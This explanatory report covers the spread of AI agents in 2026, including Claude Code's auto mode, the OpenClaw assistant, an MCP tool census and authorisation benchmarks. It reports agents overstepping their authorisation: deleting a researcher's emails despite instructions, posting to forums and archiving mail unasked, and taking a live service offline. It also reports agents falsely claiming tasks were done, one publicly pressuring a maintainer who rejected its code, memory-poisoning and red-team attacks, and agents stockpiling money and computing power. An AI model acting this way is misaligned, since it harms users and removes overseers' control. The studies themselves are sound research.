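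By 28 September, auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor, "on every plan and provider", according to Claude Code's changelog (Anthropic, 2026). In late October Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, though their users can switch modes. Administrators can also turn auto mode off. Automated runs with nobody present start in Manual mode too, unless someone has set another mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code refuses any action in these runs that needs approval and was not approved in advance. Some of these runs started in auto mode for about two weeks, until Anthropic reversed that change on 16 October.

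The new default mainly affects people who had left the prompts on. Those who had already made bypass mode their default keep it, although Claude Code may ask once whether they want to switch. Auto mode would be a clear improvement for them, because they currently have almost no checks. But people who had been reading every prompt carefully lose a check under the new default. The testers' results suggest that few people do this, but those who do may be working on the systems where a mistake would do the most harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

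Auto mode also "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", according to Anthropic's documentation. In February, Anthropic had described such questions as an important kind of oversight, and found that Claude Code stopped to ask them more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, asking whose files to delete would have supplied the information that the classifier lacked.

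## OpenClaw and the growth of tools that let agents act

Claude Code is mainly a tool for programmers, while OpenClaw is a general assistant that can handle email, files, web browsing and whatever else its owner connects to it. It is free and open-source, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The owner installs it on a computer, picks a language model from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and sends requests through a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The model decides what to do, and OpenClaw carries it out on the computer.

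### What OpenClaw can reach

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw, when installed on a personal computer, can by default use every file, saved login and service on the machine. Someone who installs it to sort their email therefore also gives it access to any tax returns stored there, unless they restrict it first. The furniture firm's purchasing assistant had one account with a spending limit, but an OpenClaw agent on the manager's laptop could use any account with a login saved there. An owner can limit this access by running OpenClaw on a separate machine and connecting only a few services, for example with read-only access to a calendar.

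OpenClaw can also act when nobody has sent it a message. Every 30 minutes, by default, it prompts the model to work through a checklist and contact the owner if something needs attention. Owners can also schedule tasks, such as a briefing at seven every morning. Shapira and colleagues found that these features often failed, and that their agents rarely used them to pursue a goal independently. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own.

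OpenClaw keeps its memory between sessions in ordinary text files, which record what it has learned, who its owner is and how it should behave. The model receives these files at the start of each session and can rewrite them, including its own operating instructions. Owners can also add "skills", packages of instructions and scripts often written by strangers. The scripts run directly on the computer, so the model may never examine what they do.

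### How OpenClaw spread

Peter Steinberger, a software developer, built the first version of OpenClaw in about an hour, according to UT Austin's *Eight Weeks from Side Project to Enterprise Security Problem*. It came out in late 2025 and was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. In early 2026 it became one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever. Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks, though one owner could register several.

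Companies also moved quickly. On 15 February, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI to work on its products. The chip company Nvidia built NemoClaw, a version for businesses, within about eight weeks of OpenClaw taking off. Volunteers were still running OpenClaw itself, and *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described them as trying to decide whether it should remain an experiment or become something companies could rely on.

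Nobody knows exactly how many people use OpenClaw, because it runs on their own machines. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, April 2026) cites a count of more than 220,000 installations. By October, OpenClaw had more than 390,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, but a star is only a bookmark, and the people who starred it may never have run it. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) counts 4.7 million downloads in a single week as 4.7 million people, although one person can download a program many times and automated systems download it too.

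Some owners left their installations exposed, meaning strangers could reach them over the internet. Tangermann, in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*, reported in March that the security firm Gen Threat Labs had found more than 18,000 exposed installations. Almost 15 per cent of them contained malicious instructions, which would be up to about 2,700 agents. ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a machine-written summary of a blog post from October, gives a much higher figure of 135,000 exposed installations. The summary does not date the count, so it is unclear from the two figures whether exposure grew.

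The project is still active, although the excitement has faded. Steinberger handed it to a non-profit foundation, which has hired its first full-time staff and hopes to make OpenClaw "the Switzerland of AI", open to every company's models. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, included changes from 933 people, 569 of them first-time contributors. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, estimated that the release contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. The October documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) covers trust boundaries, user roles and password handling. By late November the foundation's chief architect was courting large companies, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026).

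ClawBeat's October summary attributes the loss of public interest to security flaws, unstable updates and the cost of a model that keeps working in the background. It adds that OpenAI, Microsoft and Tencent built similar features into their own products. If so, fewer people may be talking about OpenClaw partly because they can get the same kind of agent elsewhere.

### The agent that did not wait

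On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue posted that an OpenClaw agent had been deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. Yue directed research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. She could not stop the agent from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini", she wrote, in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again.

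Çıtak (2026) reports in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that the agent deleted more than 200 of Yue's emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them despite commands to stop. Both rely on Yue's own account, which she supported with screenshots of the conversation.

Yue blamed the size of her inbox. Like Claude Code, OpenClaw condenses a conversation that grows too long, a step called context compaction, and Yue thought this had removed her instruction to wait. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and did not know whether she had missed one.

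If Yue was right, the agent no longer had her instruction when it deleted the emails, so it did not choose to ignore it. A permission rule like Claude Code's would not have depended on the model's memory, but Yue's agent had full permission to delete email throughout, and the only restriction was a sentence in a long conversation. The agent's promise had the same weakness, since it would affect later sessions only if the agent saved it in one of its files.

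Yue's expertise did not protect her, but the incident does not show how often such failures happen. Her post attracted attention because of her job, and owners whose agents behaved well had no failure to report.

### What researchers found when they tested it

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026. They gave each agent its own virtual machine and an account on the chat service Discord, and also set up email. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and the resulting paper describes eleven cases in which they succeeded. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, wasted computing power in loops and reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

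In one case, a researcher emailed an agent a made-up password in confidence and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After looking for alternatives and checking twice that the researcher approved, it wiped its own email setup. The agent's owner, who had not approved this, had to reinstall the email software. The message was still on the email provider's server.

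The agents refused some requests. One would not help fake the sender of an email. Shapira and colleagues tried to find which failures were possible, and explicitly did not estimate how common those failures were.

OpenClaw's documentation assumes that one trusted person operates each agent, and warns that the software does not protect people who share an agent from one another. Some of the failures therefore came from using OpenClaw in a way that its developers had warned against. But that is only a partial defence, because an agent that reads its owner's email can receive messages from anyone, even if only one person is supposed to give it orders.

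In a study accepted at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Wang and colleagues connected OpenClaw to real email, payment and file systems. They tested it with four models in 12 harmful scenarios, such as leaking financial data or deleting files. Without tampering, the agents carried out the harmful action 24.6 per cent of the time on average. After the researchers tampered with the agent's memory, behavioural instructions or skills, the average rose to between 64 and 74 per cent, depending on which they had changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 10 per cent to between 33 and 55 per cent.

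These figures come from cases that the researchers designed to cause harm, so they do not mean that a quarter of an ordinary owner's requests go wrong. The more general finding is that blocking malicious changes to an agent's memory or behavioural instructions can also block the legitimate changes that make OpenClaw useful as a personal assistant, such as learning that its owner prefers morning meetings. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before making such changes, the share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but the share of legitimate ones fell from 100 to about 6 per cent.

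Security seems to have been a minor subject among OpenClaw's users. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study published in October, kept 162 of more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw forums on Reddit as relevant to security, or about 0.6 per cent. The selection may have been strict, and people who never post may still worry about security. The posts and 180 confirmed bug reports nevertheless contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer, so some users had thought hard about it.

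### Why people refuse access in a poll and grant it in practice

Most respondents to a reader poll by Android Authority, a technology site, would not give a language model full access to their computer. Horne (2026), in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line*, reported that 43 per cent refused for security reasons and another 27 per cent were not interested. A quarter would allow it if the system were properly secured, and fewer than 4 per cent had no worries. Most of the votes came in February, when OpenClaw was spreading fastest.

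The poll is weak evidence about the general public because readers chose whether to vote and saw the question in articles about OpenClaw, at least one of which described how attackers could use its access against the owner. But even if the result were exactly right, growth could still be rapid. Among a million people with the same views, about 250,000 would grant full access if they thought it was secure. That is more than all the installations Wang and colleagues cited in April, and a million people is a tiny fraction of the world's computer users.

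The wording of the question also matters, because people asked about "full access to your computer" have to approve everything at once, including the worst thing they can imagine. People who install an agent usually have a particular chore in mind and may care more about that chore than about the access it requires.

A study at Virginia Tech provides some evidence that people want more control over agents for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers and emailing a professor. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The email scored 4.65, while the other four tasks scored between 2.40 and 2.85.

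The importance of the task does not explain this difference, because checking which version of an assignment to hand in had higher stakes than the email but received the lowest score of all. The agent only identified the right file, and the student could check it before submitting anything. The email went straight to another person and could not be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues think this combination mattered most, though they acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several other ways.

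All 20 students were troubled that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email was adequate. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning the user is satisfied with the work but wishes the agent had asked first.

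Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 also considered it more capable, and none said they would refuse to use it. Seven would use it for many daily tasks, and nine only for low-risk personal tasks. In a wider screening survey of 64 students, 6 per cent preferred to delegate fully, 5 per cent preferred full manual control, and most wanted something in between.

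OpenClaw's default settings are a poor match for these preferences. The students wanted an agent to search their files freely but stop before sending an email, while an ordinary installation gives the agent access to the whole machine. An owner can write this distinction into the agent's instructions, as Yue did, but the agent may not keep following them. So someone who sincerely opposes giving an AI full access can still grant it, because they want help with one task and the software comes with full access by default.

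The study had only 20 participants, who used fake documents and a test email account. Many said they would hesitate to connect their real accounts. Claude Code's users approve more automatically as they gain practice, which suggests that some participants would stop hesitating after a month of useful help.

### A census of 177,436 tools

OpenClaw is one product, and its popularity could reflect fashion more than a wider trend in agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines the wider market by counting the tools that developers publish for agents. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that carried out the project with the Bank of England.

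Stein counted tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. To let agents use a calendar, for example, a developer publishes a small program called an MCP server. The server offers one or more tools, such as one for reading appointments and another for creating them, which any compatible agent can use.

To find the servers, Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for the period from November 2024, when the standard came out, to February 2026. The search produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects that nobody had starred, and used a language model to filter out candidates that were not MCP servers. This left 19,388 servers, which contained 177,436 tools.

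The language model then sorted the tools into three classes. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 81 per cent of them.

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds or reads information | Searching for event tickets | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | Analyses or plans | Working through a biomedical question | 13% | 3% |
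| Action | Changes something outside the agent | Editing a file or sending an email | 36% | 65% |

Developers had published more perception tools than action tools, but people came to download action tools far more. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. (A chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same work, gives the starting figure as 24 per cent.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

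Total downloads also rose, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so action tools did not grow by replacing the others. If roughly 35 per cent of the 14 million were for perception and reasoning tools, that is 4.9 million, at least 60 times as many as in January 2025. Downloads of action tools rose by even more.

Most of the recent growth in action tools came from tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein calls these general-purpose because they are not limited to one service. An agent with a browser can do almost anything its user could do on the web, while an agent with a calendar tool may only be able to create entries. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of those downloads were of servers that let an agent take actions as well as read information. Stein points out that these tools are also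 harder to regulate, since the same browser tool can fetch a necessary document or malware.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools in the census and 90 per cent of server downloads. Business, finance and customer service came second, with 18 per cent of the tools and 5 per cent of server downloads. Most action tools were for occupations where mistakes have moderate consequences, such as running computer systems. Finance was an exception, with more tools than Stein expected for such high-stakes work, including a growing number for making payments. In high-stakes occupations, the tools typically handled the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

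AI agents increasingly help to write the tools that agents use. In January 2025, 6 per cent of new MCP servers showed clear signs that a coding agent had helped to make them, and by February 2026, 62 per cent did. Stein counted only servers with explicit traces, such as a credit to Claude Code in the project's history, so the true share was probably higher.

### What a download measures

Stein uses downloads as a proxy for use, but a download shows only that a person or an automated process installed a server. It does not show whether an agent called the tools, how often, or whether a person approved each call. A company that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job may download the same server hundreds of times, while someone who installs it once and uses it daily adds only one download.

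The data also leave out a lot of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download figures. The data also exclude people who switch on a ready-made connection in a chatbot's settings and companies that build private tools or use servers hosted by someone else. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what agents do in routine work.

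The way Stein converted server downloads into shares for each class matters as well. Downloading a server counts as one use of every tool on it. Suppose that 1,000 people download a server with ten action tools, and 5,000 people download another with a single perception tool. The count would be:

Action: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000

Perception: 5,000 × 1 = 5,000

Action tools would account for two-thirds of the "use", even though five times as many people had installed the perception tool. This invented example shows how a few popular packages with many tools could raise the action share. The rise from 27 to 65 per cent is good evidence that developers are installing many more tools that can act, but it does not mean that 65 per cent of what agents do is action.

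Two comparisons suggest that software work does dominate, but by less than the download figures indicate. Smithery records when agents use servers through its own service, and IT tools made up about 80 per cent of that use rather than 90. Stein also cites a survey of 306 people who build or run agents. Of the 69 who described what their agents were for, 48 per cent named technology, 44 per cent finance and banking, and 42 per cent corporate services. Respondents could evidently give more than one answer, and a bank with one small agent counts as much as a bank with thousands, so the percentages are not directly comparable with downloads. But they suggest that much of the use in finance and offices involves private tools that a search of public ones would miss.

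### How far organisations let agents go

Organisations have been warier of OpenClaw than individual enthusiasts have. On 19 February, four days before Yue's post, Slashdot carried a story that Meta and other AI firms had restricted its use because of security fears. Version 2.0 was partly a response to such concerns. ClawBeat's October summary describes a business edition that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer and holds some actions for approval.

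Organisations that build their own agents also limit them. In the survey of 306 practitioners, 68 per cent of those who deployed agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person had to intervene. Stein presents this as restraint, which it is compared with letting an OpenClaw agent run around the clock.

However, an agent can still do a lot in ten steps without a person. It might only read ten documents, but with action tools it might instead send ten emails or change ten customer records. A ten-step limit would have kept Yue's loss to ten emails if her agent had deleted the 200 one at a time, but it would have made no difference if the agent had deleted them all with one command.

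## Whether agents stay within what their users authorised

An AI agent can complete a task and still do something its user never authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a test run in which a developer asks an agent why some code will not compile and lets it consult a programming forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts a reply on the forum from the developer's account, including sensitive code.

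An agent can also exceed its authorisation without causing harm. The forum reply leaked code, but it would have been overreach even if it had only said thank you, because the developer had agreed to reading, not posting. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a woman called Emily asks an agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotional emails. Emily loses nothing she wanted to keep, but she had asked only for suggestions, and the agent made a decision that was hers to make.

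A similar case happened at Meta in March 2026. The Information reported that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum, and the agent answered on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer should have seen the answer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). The advice was wrong, an employee acted on it, and for almost two hours Meta staff had access to company and user data they should not have had. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

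### AuthorizationBench

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench, a set of tests that measures how often agents overreach. They began with 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. For each case they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions the user had not authorised. They then varied the setting, the harm at stake and the source of temptation to produce 286 tasks in ten fields, including travel, finance and healthcare.

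Every task puts pressure on the agent to overstep. The instruction may be vague, a similar item may be next to the one the user mentioned, or the proper procedure may take longer than a shortcut. In 118 tasks the pressure is malicious, such as a planted command or a forged approval. The test software does not block the forbidden action, but the agent can always finish the task in a permitted way. The agent can also write to a simulated user, who replies only when contacted and refuses requests for anything forbidden.

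Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent frameworks. A framework is the software that runs a model and supplies its tools. These choices give 24 configurations:

4 × 2 × 3 = 24

286 × 24 = 6,864 runs

The agents overreached in 19.2 per cent of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6 per cent, for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both models ran at high effort in the same framework.

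Agents overreached about as often when they completed a task as when they did not. They overreached in 19.1 per cent of the 6,327 runs they completed and 19.7 per cent of the 537 they did not. Completion and overreach were also uncorrelated across the 24 configurations, so a company cannot use an agent's completion rate to judge whether it will keep to its instructions. In one failed run, a user asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash for the current quarter's target figure. The agent listed the computer's running processes, searched folders outside its workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

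More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort, but the effect differed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 per cent, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2 to 19.6 per cent. The other two models hardly changed. Longer reasoning might help a model notice a limit or find a reason to cross one, and these results cannot separate the two effects.

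In 87 pairs of tasks that differed mainly in the kind of pressure, agents overreached more often under benign pressure (23.5 per cent of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6 per cent). Developers have worked hard to make models resist planted commands, and may have done less to teach them that users may not want more than they asked for. However, the attacks used planted text that was fixed in advance, and an attacker who could revise it after each failure would probably do better.

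In 91 other pairs, the agents also overreached almost as often when the extra action would directly cause harm (17.9 per cent of runs) as when it would not (20.8 per cent). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Some overreach was predictable. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration, and an agent overreached at least once in 24 per cent of these sets of three. If each run had carried an independent 19.2 per cent chance, the figure would have been about twice as high:

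1 − 0.808³ ≈ 0.47

An agent evidently tends to overstep on the same tasks each time, so a company could find many of those tasks in advance by testing its agent on the company's own work.

Agents that wrote to the user before finishing overreached in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. This does not show that asking prevents overreach, because more careful agents may also ask more often. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs in which the agent contacted the user, it did so only after it had first overstepped.

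### Why one run in five is not an everyday rate

Zhang and colleagues' data do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorised. They started from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong, added a temptation to every task, and left out the permission checks that many real products have. Most requests to an agent are more routine than these tasks. On the other hand, they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed beforehand, and no run lasted much longer than five minutes, so they could have missed other kinds of overreach and any that develops over days.

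The rate also depends on how a researcher defines overreach. *OverAct* (2026), a test with 720 episodes, counts any tool use that the user's literal words do not require, and warns that some users would welcome the extra tool use. Even under Zhang and colleagues' narrower definition, some cases are hard to classify. When a user asked an AI agent to send the dates of some performances to a booking agent, the AI also sent the venues and ticket tiers. A human checker considered this overreach and the AI judge did not, though the two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both examined.

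*SNARE* (2026) reports an almost identical figure for coding agents, 19.5 per cent over 10,000 runs. The match is probably a coincidence, because its scenarios were also designed to draw out overreach, and how often agents overreach depends on the design of the scenarios.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding products 500 harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a company's live passwords. Across about 7,500 runs, the rate of overreach varied from 0.2 to 27.7 per cent depending on the product and model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code, but in only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, a framework that stopped to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, so stopping to ask had no obvious drawback.

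The comparison is unfair to Claude Code because Qu and colleagues switched off its permission checks, which people normally leave on. OpenHands also did less well in AuthorizationBench, where it was only slightly better than the other two frameworks, at 18.1 per cent against 19.6 and 19.7. Whether the software pauses for approval probably matters more than who made it.

Qu and colleagues also tested whether telling the agent its limits helps. They used 76 pairs of requests that were identical except for a paragraph on what the user consented to. Removing that paragraph raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0.0 to 17.1 per cent with one model, and by 12 and 17 percentage points with two others. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that permission checkers do much better when the request includes the limits. But Qu and colleagues had picked these pairs by hand. When they also varied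 the wording and other features of the tasks, the effect for the first model shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. Stating limits takes little effort and seems to help, though perhaps much less than the results from the hand-picked pairs suggest.

Agents are capable of staying within their authorisation more often than they do. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) offered agents a tempting shortcut in each of 648 tests. For 86 per cent of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without the agent exceeding its authorisation.

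### Rules that users write themselves

Few people will write a paragraph of limits for every request. Standing rules, such as "never spend money", might make that unnecessary. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules in August with 113 Americans from outside the software industry.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day, which included email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The seven that went beyond those tasks included reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

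One group had to approve or refuse every action. For another group, an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven overreaches. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| How permission worked | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
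|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model allows some, person decides the rest | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person's own standing rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved every action, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. Their 14.5-point gap with the model-screened group was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

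The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 245 overreaching actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, or 67 per cent. The group that was prompted for every action approved only 40 per cent of the same kinds of action.

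Part of this difference could come from selection, since the strictest people may have chosen "never" and so received fewer prompts. But selection cannot explain most of it, because 148 of the 245 overreaches (60 per cent) went ahead even counting the actions that rules settled automatically. The difference also remains after excluding the mildest overreach, a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone approved. The approval rates are then 61 per cent for people with rules and 32 per cent for people who were asked to approve every action.

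Yan could not establish why the rule-writers were more lenient. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so their sense of control was a poor indicator of how much they had blocked.

The experiment has weaknesses. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and the four categories were broad. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment. Among randomly assigned participants, the gap between the rule-writing group and the group that approved everything was slightly larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of these participants had written rules.

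Both actions that involved private information were overreaches, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never". None of the 35 could have known when they set the rule that both actions would be overreaches, and "ask" must have looked like the prudent choice.

AuthorizationBench's simulated user refused every forbidden proposal, whereas Yan's participants approved between 40 and 67 per cent of the overreaches they were asked about. An agent that asks first would therefore probably do more unrequested things for a real person than for the simulated one, though with that person's agreement. Yan's participants were still much stricter than the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment, who rejected only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The two studies differed in their people, tasks and approval prompts. Yan described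 each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, while a coding agent usually shows a command.

### What kinds of overreach people report

User reports give a better idea of what overreach looks like in practice than benchmarks do. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI. They found 6,623 descriptions of agents handling a task in a way the user had not expected, and sorted them into 23 categories.

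"Autonomy boundary failures" made up 15.7 per cent of all the descriptions. Most commonly, the agent did work outside its task (7.5 per cent). In other cases it took a consequential step without asking (4.2 per cent) or bypassed a security control (1.3 per cent). More rarely, an agent that had been asked only for advice started rewriting the document, or an agent gave too much authority to other agents it had started. The group also includes the opposite complaint, that an agent kept asking when it should have proceeded (1.2 per cent).

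Users complained more about wasted time and money (29.0 per cent) and about agents that departed from instructions or agreed plans (26.8 per cent). Some of these departures must also be overreach, for instance when an agent edits a file the user told it to leave alone.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 695 more serious incidents from two public databases that draw mainly on press reports. The most common of its 12 kinds of failure, found in 261 incidents, was boundary violation, in which an agent does more than the user asked or reaches further than the user realised. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The category is broad, though, and also includes an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot.

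In another 44 incidents, a user granted an agent authority for one purpose and the agent used it for others. These made up 12 per cent of incidents in which the agent worked largely alone, compared with 4 per cent of those in which a person took part at each step. Boundary violations accounted for 38 per cent of both groups. The difference in how often authority spread makes sense, because an agent that works alone is more likely to carry permissions from one job to the next. However, Wang and colleagues warn that such counts reflect what people reported, not how often these incidents happen.

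Mittal and colleagues checked how misleading complaints can be by showing 73 frequent users of agents short descriptions of the failures and asking which ones they had experienced. The ranking of failures from their answers did not correlate with the ranking from Reddit reports. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3 per cent of the Reddit reports, and none of the 73 had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure unprompted.

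Complaints about overreach are probably biased in both directions. They overrepresent dramatic failures, because a deleted database makes the news but few people would write a post about an agent that archived some promotional emails. They also omit failures that users haven't noticed. The users in the study expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to spot, and bypassed security controls ranked as the most serious. Only 5 of the 17 people asked had experienced such a bypass, as far as they knew. Even a complete set of complaints could not provide a failure rate, because it would not include the number of tasks that went well.

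### Does overreach add influence?

Most of the overreach in these studies looks like misplaced helpfulness. For example, an agent deletes a file because the user wanted a tidy folder, or posts an answer because somebody asked a question. But the benchmarks record actions, not motives, and none tested whether agents overstep more often when they stand to gain from it.

The closest evidence on this question comes from research on how agents choose tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often pick a tool with more power than the task requires, especially after a weaker tool has failed temporarily. This could mean that the agents want power or only that they want to finish the task. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that agents were less likely to turn to powerful tools too early when they could see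 how much privilege each tool carried, while irrelevant labels in the same format made no difference. An agent seeking power should have used the privilege labels to find more powerful tools, so it seems more likely that the agents had not been paying attention to privilege.

Even a well-intentioned breach of authorisation matters if it lets the agent do more afterwards. Yue's OpenClaw agent gained nothing it could use later by deleting emails, but an agent that reads a password can use it in the next step or save it in a memory file, and the user may never find out. In one of *SNARE*'s examples, four coding agents were given the simple job of moving a database to a new format, and all four exposed the live system's credentials, which they had no need to handle directly.

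An agent can also gain access it did not seek. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned a bug to Kiro, the company's coding agent, and Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated permissions. Two people normally had to approve changes to live systems, but these permissions let Kiro bypass that rule. It deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues do not describe anyone deciding that an agent should be able to do this alone. Amazon tightened its review rules afterwards.

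At Meta, an employee trusted the advice in the agent's forum reply and made the mistake that exposed the data. The agent did not need to access the data itself, because its advice influenced someone who could.

One incident collected by Wang and colleagues is harder to describe as helpfulness. An agent built on OpenClaw submitted code to an open-source project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected the code because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. It may only have been imitating how people behave in such disputes, but the post put public pressure on someone who had rejected its code.

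Users do not always lose trust in an agent that oversteps its task. In Mittal and colleagues' study, people who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than people who had only imagined it, and were more willing to go on delegating. They may have learned how to cope, or the study, which covered frequent users, may have missed people whom such failures had put off. One participant whose agent had gone beyond its task discarded all its changes and redid the work by hand, but rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

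## Agents that handle money, computing power and hired labour

An agent that oversteps often gains something useful in only one place. Permission to reorder varnish, for example, doesn't help it rent a server. But money can buy almost anything an agent might need, including computing power and people's time. An agent can use computing power to do work that customers pay for, and a hired worker can sign for a parcel or unlock a door. Carlsmith lists money, computing power and labour as separate mechanisms, but an agent with enough of one can usually exchange it for the others.

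Resources can also outlast the task. If the furniture firm's manager closes the purchasing assistant's account, its authority to place orders ends immediately. But a rebate it has left with Birch as credit and a server it has paid for until next spring both remain. These do little harm if they are in the firm's name, because the firm can spend the credit and cancel the server. They matter much more if only the agent knows about them or can reach them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect an escaped AI from public information, adds that, unlike a human adversary, an agent becomes more capable when it gains computing power, and can use that added ability to gain more computing power.

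### A month in charge of the office shop

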